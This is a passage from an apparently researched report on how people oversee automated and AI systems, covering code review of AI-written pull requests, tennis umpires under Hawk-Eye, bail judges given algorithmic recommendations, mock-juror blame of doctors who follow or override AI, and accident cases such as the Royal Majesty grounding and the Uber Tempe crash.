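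The study covers one company with unlimited spending on AI tools. The researchers could only describe its overall trend in reviewing, and had no company without the productivity goal for comparison. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the public code of 224 organisations with AI projects. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a share that stayed roughly constant from early 2024. For those with traces of AI, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

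Developers who run whole fleets of agents have a lower review rate, with people reviewing less than 30% of their pull requests. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so much of the difference between them and other developers already existed, perhaps because they work on projects with few colleagues. The agents might explain only the further fall from 50%.

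### Tennis umpires under review

In 2006, professional tennis began using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed, to check umpires' calls. Players can challenge an in or out call by asking for a review. A large screen shows the result to everybody in the stadium, and the call changes if the umpire was wrong.

Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024; figures from the November 2026 version), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's singles matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. Some tournaments already had the cameras recording where balls landed before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could identify mistaken calls in both groups of matches, including those no player challenged. Hawk-Eye's reported average error is 3.6 mm, which makes it a far better standard for judging these calls than researchers have for most human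 decisions.

The two possible mistakes have different consequences for the line umpire. If she wrongly calls a ball in during a rally and the review shows it was out, the player who challenged wins the point. If she wrongly calls a ball out, she has stopped the rally. The chair umpire, who is in charge of the match, then has to judge whether the call interfered with play, and either award the point or have the players replay it. Players can dispute that decision too.

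With review, umpires less often made the awkward mistake of calling a ball out when it was in, but more often called a ball in when it was out. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among those that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. These estimates account for differences in ball speed, score, round and type of tournament.

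Umpires' overall accuracy did not clearly change with review. Their initial error rate for all balls within 100 mm of the line was 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Umpires also showed no sign of taking less care because the system would correct them. The table gives the unadjusted number of mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes per 100 calls | Without review | With review, before corrections | With review, after corrections |
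|---|---|---|---|
| Ball out, umpire called it in | 5.61 | 6.19 | 4.10 |
| Ball in, umpire called it out | 8.28 | 6.27 | 4.92 |
| Total | 13.89 | 12.46 | 9.02 |

After corrections, fewer mistakes of both kinds remained. About 70% of the total improvement came from overturning calls, and the rest came from the difference in umpires' initial calls. Almog and colleagues calculate that if wrongly calling a ball in did more than about four times as much harm as wrongly calling one out, this difference would make review less valuable than forecast by assuming that umpires' initial calls would stay the same. There is no obvious reason for such a ratio in tennis, but in medicine missing a disease can be far worse than a false alarm.

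### Embarrassment or learning?

The pattern is consistent with umpires wanting to avoid an embarrassing dispute, but they may also have learned from Hawk-Eye reviews that they were calling too many close balls out. Without review, they judged 42.8% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line to be in, compared with 49.0% with review. The published error rates imply that about half of these balls were in.

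Learning should have reduced mistakes on the closest balls, but the error rate on serves within 20 mm of the line rose by 7.3 percentage points. The error rate on other shots at this distance fell, but the drop could be due to chance. Learning alone therefore does not explain the results very well, at least for serves.

Almog and colleagues also found that, within a match, umpires became more likely to call close balls in after a review overturned an "out" call, and less likely after a review overturned an "in" call. The response was stronger after a mistaken "out" call, by 8.9 percentage points per reversal in one analysis. Umpires may have reacted this way because they dreaded another dispute, or because they had learned that they tend to call balls out too early.

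Differences between the tournaments could account for some of the shift. The matches without review came from only seven tournaments, nearly all earlier than the others. Almog and colleagues measured the shift as the difference between the changes on the two sides of the line, and found a difference of 14.5 percentage points. When they compared only tournaments that appeared both with and without review, it fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also could not identify individual umpires, although a senior official told them that the pool of umpires and their training had not changed substantially and that nobody had told umpires to call more balls in.

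Television showed viewers the mistakes before players could challenge them. With challenges, the exposure became immediate, took place in the stadium and altered the score. Any of these changes could have mattered more than publicity itself, and the study can't separate their effects.

The shift seemed to be stronger in the early rounds of tennis tournaments than in quarter-finals, semi-finals and finals, where organisers tend to use more skilled umpires. Almog and colleagues compare this with a finding by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) that less skilled radiologists were more likely to diagnose pneumonia in healthy patients, because missing a real case does more harm than a false diagnosis. People who find it harder to tell the cases apart may choose the safer mistake more often. But Almog and colleagues did not formally test the difference between rounds, and the later rounds also have higher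 stakes.

### Bail judges and official recommendations

A bail judge decides whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everybody can see the mistake, but nobody can know whether a person she detained would have caused trouble. She therefore risks much more blame for releasing a defendant than for detaining one, and an official recommendation to be lenient might reduce the risk of blame for release.

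Kentucky has used formulas to assess defendants' risk since 1976. The version used from March 2011 to July 2013 gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24, according to the Minneapolis Fed, a regional central bank. Scores up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Before June 2011, judges saw the score without any recommendation. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter's summary of research by the Minneapolis Fed economist Alex Albright, explains that judges also received recommendations after that date, but only in cases below a certain score.

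*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) separates the effect of advice on bail judges from the effect of information. It found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. For example, if judges would otherwise have been lenient in 30 of 100 such cases, they would have been lenient in about 39 to 42. The judges already had risk scores before the recommendations were introduced, so better predictions of risk can't explain the increase.

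Albright's earlier slides describe the recommendation as "cover" for the judge. A mistake does her less harm if her decision agreed with official advice. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge becomes stricter if she is penalized for bad releases that went against an algorithm's advice. A recommendation to release could have the same effect as removing such a penalty, making her willing to release people she had considered too great a risk to her reputation.

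Albright has become more cautious about this interpretation. In the March 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated the increase at 50% and wrote that recommendations gave judges "reputational cover" for visible mistakes such as a violent rearrest. In April 2025, Albright lowered the estimate to 30% to 40% and wrote of reduced liability. The latest abstract keeps that estimate but refers only to a change in "the cost of certain decisions".

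The broader wording is easier to defend because fear of blame is only one possible reason to follow a recommendation. A judge who departs from one may have to spend time justifying herself, or may feel that she is disobeying the legislature. She might also learn from the recommendation what level of risk other officials consider acceptable, even if it does not improve the prediction. None of these explanations requires her to worry about press coverage. A researcher could test for cover more directly by comparing judges whose mistakes attract different amounts of publicity. Surveys can test whether people blame a judge less for following a recommendation.

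*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) offers some support for the idea that judges care about how their decisions look. It describes how judges use risk scores to manage their legitimacy under bureaucratic, legal and political pressure. The same concern could make a judge ignore a score if her community distrusts algorithms or expects her to be tough on crime.

### When recommendations change little

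A large effect in marginal cases can have little effect on the jail population. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) reported that reforms built around risk assessment in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates. Judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. It adds that judges' apparent disregard of recommendations had undercut the limited success of such tools.

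These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Albright's figure concerns the type of bail decision for defendants near the cut-off. Some defendants given lenient terms might otherwise have paid their bail and gone home, so their treatment could have improved without changing the number of people in jail. An average over all judges can also hide a strong response from some judges and none from others.

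The effect may also depend on the defendant's race. In the earlier slides, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, so giving both groups the same recommendation did not lead to equal treatment. If a recommendation protects judges from blame, some may have felt less protected when the defendant was Black, or been less willing to rely on that protection.

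Judges may override an algorithm without having any useful information that it lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) estimates that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% may have had useful private information, so a ban on overriding could make their decisions worse.

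The estimate is difficult to make because researchers can see whether released defendants returned to court, but not whether detained defendants would have. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to address this gap, but their result rests on more assumptions than a measurement of where a tennis ball landed. It also shows only how well the overrides worked, not why judges made them. A judge who overrides advice and detains people to protect herself could have the same poor record as one who misjudges their risk.

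### Comparison with the laboratory

Laboratory and field findings are most consistent on the effort of checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when they had to type in the right value. At the company in He and colleagues' study, reviewers with twice as many pull requests did not write more comments per person. A change in trust does not seem to be the main reason in either case, so giving reviewers more time or making objections easier to raise would probably achieve more than a campaign to make them more sceptical.

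The two studies agree less about monitoring. Muir and Moray's operators watched an automatic pump less as they came to trust it, while Claude Code users interrupted their agent more often even as they let it run without approval. The difference is perhaps partly because the operators could do little with a pump except watch it or switch it off. Users of a coding agent can correct it and let it carry on, so interrupting it disrupts the work little. Anthropic's figures can't show how closely users were watching between interruptions.

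Accountability had no significant effect on the professional pilots in Mosier and colleagues' simulator, but the tennis umpires studied by Almog and colleagues appear to have changed their decisions when players could have them publicly reviewed. Experience alone therefore can't make people immune to accountability. The pilots received only a general instruction, while an umpire could see a particular call overturned moments after making it. The umpires' reaction also matches Tetlock and Mellers's warning that accountability may change which mistakes people make without making them better at telling cases apart. Almog and colleagues would have reported a clear improvement if they had counted only wrong "out" calls.

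Experiments are worst at reproducing people's freedom to change how they work with a system. Skitka's participants could not turn off the aid's messages or use another program to check them, but users of Claude Code turned off permission requests, and the company in He and colleagues' study moved much of its reviewing to AI. These decisions can affect how many errors people catch more than their attitude to any single recommendation does, because someone who never sees a change to the code cannot find a mistake in it, even if she distrusts the system that wrote it.

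## Surveys and hypothetical cases about blame

Bail judges may follow official recommendations partly because they expect less blame if a decision goes wrong. Whether they are right to expect this depends on how other people judge them. Researchers have mostly studied such judgements by describing a decision to people, or letting them watch one, and asking how responsible the decision-maker was. In most of the medical studies, people judged doctors more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice than for following it. But people tend to think less of a colleague for using AI at all.

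### Measuring an operator's share

To tell whether people hold an operator too responsible, a researcher needs something to compare their answers with. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure how much of a choice comes from the operator alone and not from the system:

share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of the action, a measure of its uncertainty. A choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain one has an entropy of 0. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the system's output. If the operator always obeys the system, no uncertainty remains and her share is 0. If she ignores the system, knowing its output doesn't help predict her action, and her share is 1.

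Suppose an aid marks half of all items as defective, and an inspector agrees with it 90% of the time, whichever mark it gives. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X | Y) is about 0.47 bits, so her share is 47%, although she overrules the aid only one time in ten. Her share would be the same if she overruled it at random, because the measure describes how much she influences the decision and not how well she uses that influence.

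### Actors and observers

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) put 60 engineering students into pairs. One student, the actor, sorted factory items into intact and defective by the height of a rectangle on a screen, with help from a red or green signal. The other sat behind the actor and watched. The heights of intact and defective items overlapped so much that an actor without help could expect to be right only about 69% of the time. Each pair worked with two alert systems, one no better than the actor and one that was right 87% of the time.

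| | Less accurate system | More accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's share with the best use of the system | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Actor's responsibility, rated by actors (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Actor's responsibility, rated by observers (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Actors overruled the better system too often. The published response rates imply that they sorted about 81% of items correctly with it, whereas always following it would have given 87%.

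Observers saw less difference between the two systems than actors did, and rated the actor as more responsible when the system was good. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities, and suggest that a manager further from the work might be even more biased.

The result is weaker evidence of overestimation than it appears. Averaged over both systems, actors' and observers' ratings did not differ significantly. Actors also contributed a lot with the better system, even if they should not have. If the rating scale ran evenly from 0 to 100%, the observers' 3.1 would correspond to 35%, which is less than the measured 49%. Observers overestimated an ideal operator's share, but did not clearly overestimate these actors' share.

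### A false alarm at a dairy

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the measure to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor signals that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and signals that a container is empty when it still holds milk. Flushing that container costs an average of 5,040 shekels. An operator who doubts the signal can climb up and check, but if the container is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

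The signal is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that their memory of which containers held milk was right 90% of the time. Even when an operator remembers milk in the container, the chance that he is right and the signal is wrong is only about 0.2%. Flushing then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with almost 750 for looking. The best policy is always to obey the signal, which makes the operator's causal share zero.

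Five employees read three stories about such signals. In the first, an operator obeyed a false signal and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The shift supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager all thought he had acted wrongly and was fully responsible. They were more forgiving in the second story, where the signal was more plausible and the loss was 2,000 shekels. In the third, the operator checked the signal and found it was right. Most of the five approved of his checking, but three still held him responsible for the cost of the delay. An operator at this factory could therefore expect some blame for a loss whether he obeyed the signal or checked it.

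Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five people are too few to provide more than anecdotal evidence. The managers also had a better case than a causal share of zero implies. In the first story, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and he pointed out that the operator could have called him. The calculation compares flushing only with climbing the container, but calling would have been much easier.

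### Doctors who accept or reject advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor as jurors might. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with lower ratings indicating more blame.

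In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them, while American juries decide for themselves whether a doctor was negligent. Both studies published average ratings, not the share of participants who found the doctor at fault.

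| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published text gives one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

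In the first study, following the AI's advice raised the doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the AI recommended, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. A doctor who gave the high dose on the AI's advice therefore got a better rating than one who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice. This result contradicts the legal scholars who expected juries to punish doctors for following unusual advice.

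Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The order of the four ratings was the same, but following the AI improved ratings by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. When the AI recommended the high dose, American participants' ratings no longer differed significantly between accepting and rejecting its advice. The effect may have shrunk because attitudes to AI changed in three years, or because the later study worded its question differently.

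Among the German public, the AI's support for the high dose made almost no difference. German doctors were more lenient than either public sample and seemed to give the AI's advice more weight, particularly when it supported the high dose, although their sample was small (248). In all three later groups, even the worst-rated decision had an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. People were more willing to excuse the doctor when she followed advice, but most of them may have been willing to excuse her anyway.

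### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, that measured the share of people who found fault. More than 1,300 adults read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table uses the more exact figures from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

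| What participants read about AI | Sided with patient: brain bleed | Sided with patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

(For lung cancer, published summaries disagree about which of the first two groups was at 63.5% and which at 65.2%.)

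The share of respondents who sided with the patient was not significantly lower when the AI also missed the bleed than when the radiologist used no AI. It was about 17 percentage points higher when the AI found the bleed.

The error rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Knowing this rate may have helped participants see that such bleeds are easy to miss. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, a company in the field, reports that the share of participants who blamed the radiologist for dismissing a correct alarm fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned that half of the AI's alarms were false. Much of the blame for overruling the AI thus seems to come from assuming it is nearly always right. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, similarly suggests that people often think of AI as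 magic.

A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, compared two ways of reading a scan with AI. In both, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist called the scan normal. Nearly 75% of participants faulted the radiologist when she read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, this fell to 53% when she first read it alone and then again with the AI's result.

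Participants gave the radiologist credit for a careful method even though it led to the same mistake, which is how process accountability is supposed to work. But the radiologist was hypothetical, so the experiment can't show whether a second reading finds more bleeds. A hospital could adopt second readings as legal protection without making patients any safer.

Radiologists may still be better off with AI despite the penalty for disagreeing with it, because AI can also prevent mistakes. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten brain bleeds, every patient would sue, and her chance of losing each case equals the share in the table. She would expect to lose 5.6 cases. If an AI flags eight of the ten bleeds, and she accepts six of the flags and dismisses two, she misses only four bleeds, two of them against the AI's advice. She would then expect to lose about 2.5 cases.

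### Following or overriding

This evidence suggests that a doctor risks more blame for overriding an AI than for following it, at least when the AI recommends standard care or finds something she missed. By the earlier calculation of blame, she therefore has a reason to follow advice that she thinks is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

However, none of the radiology cases involved a false alarm that led a doctor to treat a healthy patient. If jurors would hardly blame the doctor for that mistake, she could protect herself by accepting every alarm, and some patients would receive unnecessary treatment. If jurors would blame her heavily, she would have a reason to judge each alarm on its merits.

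The dairy managers, by contrast, blamed an operator for obeying a signal. Meier, Wylie and Laham offer a possible explanation in *Who's to Blame?*. Across three studies covering driving, medicine and military decisions, 628 participants put more blame on whichever party, human or machine, had broken a norm. In the chemotherapy story, the hospital used the AI routinely, so a doctor who rejected its standard advice departed from both medical custom and hospital practice. At the dairy, the managers apparently expected the operator to consult his supervisor. If blame depends on local norms, an employer can change an operator's incentives by stating in advance when to override the system. Tobia and colleagues predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as its use becomes more common.

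Some operators may get most of the blame whatever they do. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants thought a supervisor deserved more punishment when the AI that did wrong was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. Giving an employee the title of supervisor may therefore expose her to more blame without making her more able to prevent errors.

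Doctors expect blame whether they follow a machine's recommendation or reject it. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist imagined trusting a machine's judgement about a patient who then died by suicide, and concluded, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault, you know." Others worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with a recommendation.

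### What colleagues think of people who use AI

The doctors in the mock-juror studies worked with AI that their hospitals had already adopted. Many employees decide for themselves whether to use AI, and this decision can also affect their reputation.

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. Employees expected others to think them lazier and less competent if they got help from AI rather than another source. Participants did rate people who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than people who had other help or none. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* found that people were also less willing to help colleagues who worked with AI.

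The penalty for using AI remains even when the work is equally good. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical code. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Because all the reviewers saw work of the same quality, the study did not test whether an outstanding result would make up for the penalty.

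It is less clear whether the penalty disappears once using AI is normal. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), an earlier summary of the research by Reif and colleagues, reports that in a hiring task with real rewards, people who did not use AI were less likely to hire candidates who did. This suggests that the penalty may shrink as more people use AI. But the researchers did not assign people to use AI, and users may differ from non-users in other ways.

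In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people read advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The penalty was stronger among younger participants, so if younger people are more used to AI, familiarity alone does not remove it. Patients may also have different concerns from colleagues, such as whether a doctor who uses AI will listen to them.

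These findings imply that employees have poor incentives. Someone who wants to protect her reputation has reason to keep optional AI use secret, but to follow the AI's advice whenever that advice is recorded. Secrecy makes errors harder to catch, because a colleague who doesn't know that AI wrote a piece of code won't know to look for the mistakes AI typically makes.

### Limits of invented cases

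In all the mock-juror studies, participants knew that the patient had suffered harm. This suits research on malpractice, since few patients sue after a good result, but the studies can't show how much of the blame was due to hindsight. An employer who reviews a random sample of an operator's decisions, most of which turned out well, might judge overrides differently. The dairy managers blamed the operator less when the loss was smaller, but the story with the smaller loss also made the signal more believable, so either change could have reduced the blame.

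A short hypothetical case also makes the AI more prominent than it would be in a trial. The AI's correct finding is bound to seem important when it is one of only a few facts participants know about the case. Real jurors hear days of evidence, including experts for both sides, and then have to agree with one another. Their discussion could correct the belief that AI is nearly always right, or spread it to jurors who did not share it.

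Researchers also exclude people who misunderstood the case, but a court could not, so a real jury may include some. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished their survey for failing questions about the story, though the results were similar when everyone was included. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although lawyers negotiate settlements with a likely verdict in mind.

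Operators respond to the blame they expect, so even an accurate measure of blame would not show how they behave. None of these studies asked doctors to predict how jurors would rate them. The German doctors gave higher average ratings than the American public for every combination of advice and decision. If American doctors are as lenient, a doctor who imagines how her colleagues would judge a mistake may underestimate how harshly a jury would judge it.

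## Accidents, court cases and legal duties

Accident investigators may spend over a year reconstructing a decision from recordings, equipment tests and interviews, whereas mock jurors judge one from a short account. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones. It does not assign legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Courts therefore have to use other evidence to decide who should pay or be punished, and they can reach different conclusions about the same events.

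### A ship on the wrong course

On 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal off Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured nobody, but repairs and lost business cost about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to an antenna cable that came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The GPS receiver lost the satellite signal and began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading (dead reckoning). The estimate did not account for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west.

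The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the mark. The autopilot's designers expected a failed receiver to send blank or unchanging positions. The receiver also chirped for one second and showed two small abbreviations on its screen, but it stood in a chart room behind the officers' console. The installer had left the receiver's connection for a louder alarm unused. For more than 34 hours, the map on the console kept showing the ship on course.

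The crew had other ways to discover the error.

| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Plotting the position by hand every hour | Officers copied the position from the same GPS receiver |
| An alarm for disagreement between GPS and autopilot | Both were now estimating from the same speed and heading |
| A depth alarm | Someone had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of 3 |
| A separate radio navigation system | Officers did not compare it with GPS carefully, and one did not check it at all |
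| Looking for buoys | The chief officer mistook another buoy on the radar for the one he expected |

The first two checks could not have worked, however conscientious the officers were, because they compared the faulty position with itself. The other checks could have worked, and the depth alarm alone might have warned the crew 40 minutes before the grounding.

The second officer, who had the last watch, also ignored direct evidence. Lookouts reported high red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead, but he only acknowledged the reports and took no action. When the captain asked whether he had seen the next buoy, he said yes, although he had not. He later explained that the GPS had shown the ship on track.

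Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, which they associate with negligence, operators do not look at contrary evidence available to them. In the strong kind, operators know of the evidence but follow the system anyway, putting the machine's authority above their own judgement. The paper also cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. The operators had followed the system's classification of the aircraft as threats, although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

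The second officer's behaviour looks like the strong kind. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors due to an unreasonable workload from this category, but he had two lookouts to help him and the weather was good. His limited training was a better excuse. The cruise line had hired him less than six weeks earlier, and he began to stand watch alone after three weeks of learning on the job. The cruise line had not bought the classroom and simulator courses that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The manufacturer's manual warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system.

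The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's failure to train them, the deficient design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. The cruise line dismissed the second officer.

Automation may also have weakened the checks that officers made on one another. Lee and Seppelt point out that mariners using paper charts check each other's plotting and share their doubts as they work. On the Royal Majesty, the chief officer found a buoy on radar but could not see it in the glare of the setting sun. He did not tell the captain or the second officer this, so they heard his conclusion without knowing he had reason to doubt it.

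An officer who thought of the navigation system as a colleague would have expected it to report that it had lost its signal, but nothing on the console showed the loss. Cooperation requires each side to be able to observe what the other is doing, but here even the autopilot could not detect the change in the receiver.

### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash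 and back up about one second before it.

The car's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because the alarm might be false and the operator could take over if it was real. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash, not to make the impact less severe.

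Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, an independent track test also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

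The operator had almost no control in the last second before the crash, but she had more earlier. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash, and the actual operator could have put the phone away at any point in the trip.

Uber had made an operator's inattention less likely to be noticed. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the rest.

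The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Her training had included motorised dummies that moved into the road, so she knew what to look for. But people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails, and a company that depends on their attention needs a way to detect when they stop paying attention.

When Uber resumed testing, it put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera system that chimes if the operator looks away for several seconds. The second person may be the weakest of these safeguards, since pairs in Skitka's simulated cockpit missed about as many events as people working alone. The braking works even if both people are distracted.

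### Who answered for the crash

The board voted 3–0 that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed several contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority (Insurance Journal, 2019).

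The website Visual Expert objects that the board's probable cause for the Uber crash names only the operator, which does not fit the board's own evidence. The Royal Majesty case supports this objection, because the same agency counted training and design among the causes of that accident. But the ship's officers were trying to navigate, however badly, while the operator in Tempe was watching television. Still, the crash required both her inattention and a car with no other working safeguard. Calling one a cause and the other a contributing factor does not show how much each contributed.

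Criminal law treated Uber and the operator even more differently. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

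In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure that the operator had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

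This combines a claim about blame with a claim about control, and a case can fit one without the other. The Tempe crash fits the claim about blame very well, at least in criminal law, because the operator was convicted while the company that had removed her colleague from the car and switched off the emergency braking was not charged. It fits the claim about control less well, because she could have prevented the crash by doing her job.

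It is likely that the Uber operator deserved some blame for using her phone, and that punishing her alone meant Uber never faced a public trial over the decisions that made her inattention so dangerous. A defender of Elish could reply that the operator had control only on paper, because nobody can watch a reliable machine attentively for hours. There is good evidence that attention fades. But if this meant that operators had no control at all, hardly anyone who supervised reliable automation could ever be at fault, even someone who chose to watch a television show at work.

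The officers on the Royal Majesty had more control than Elish's account assumes. They had a second navigation system, a depth gauge, lookouts and hours to use them. The official finding did not protect the companies, since it faulted the cruise line's training and criticised both equipment manufacturers. The second officer lost his job, but the cruise line bore the financial loss.

### The Benavides verdict

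A third crash led to a verdict that split responsibility between the driver and the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and adjust speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV when the car hit it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

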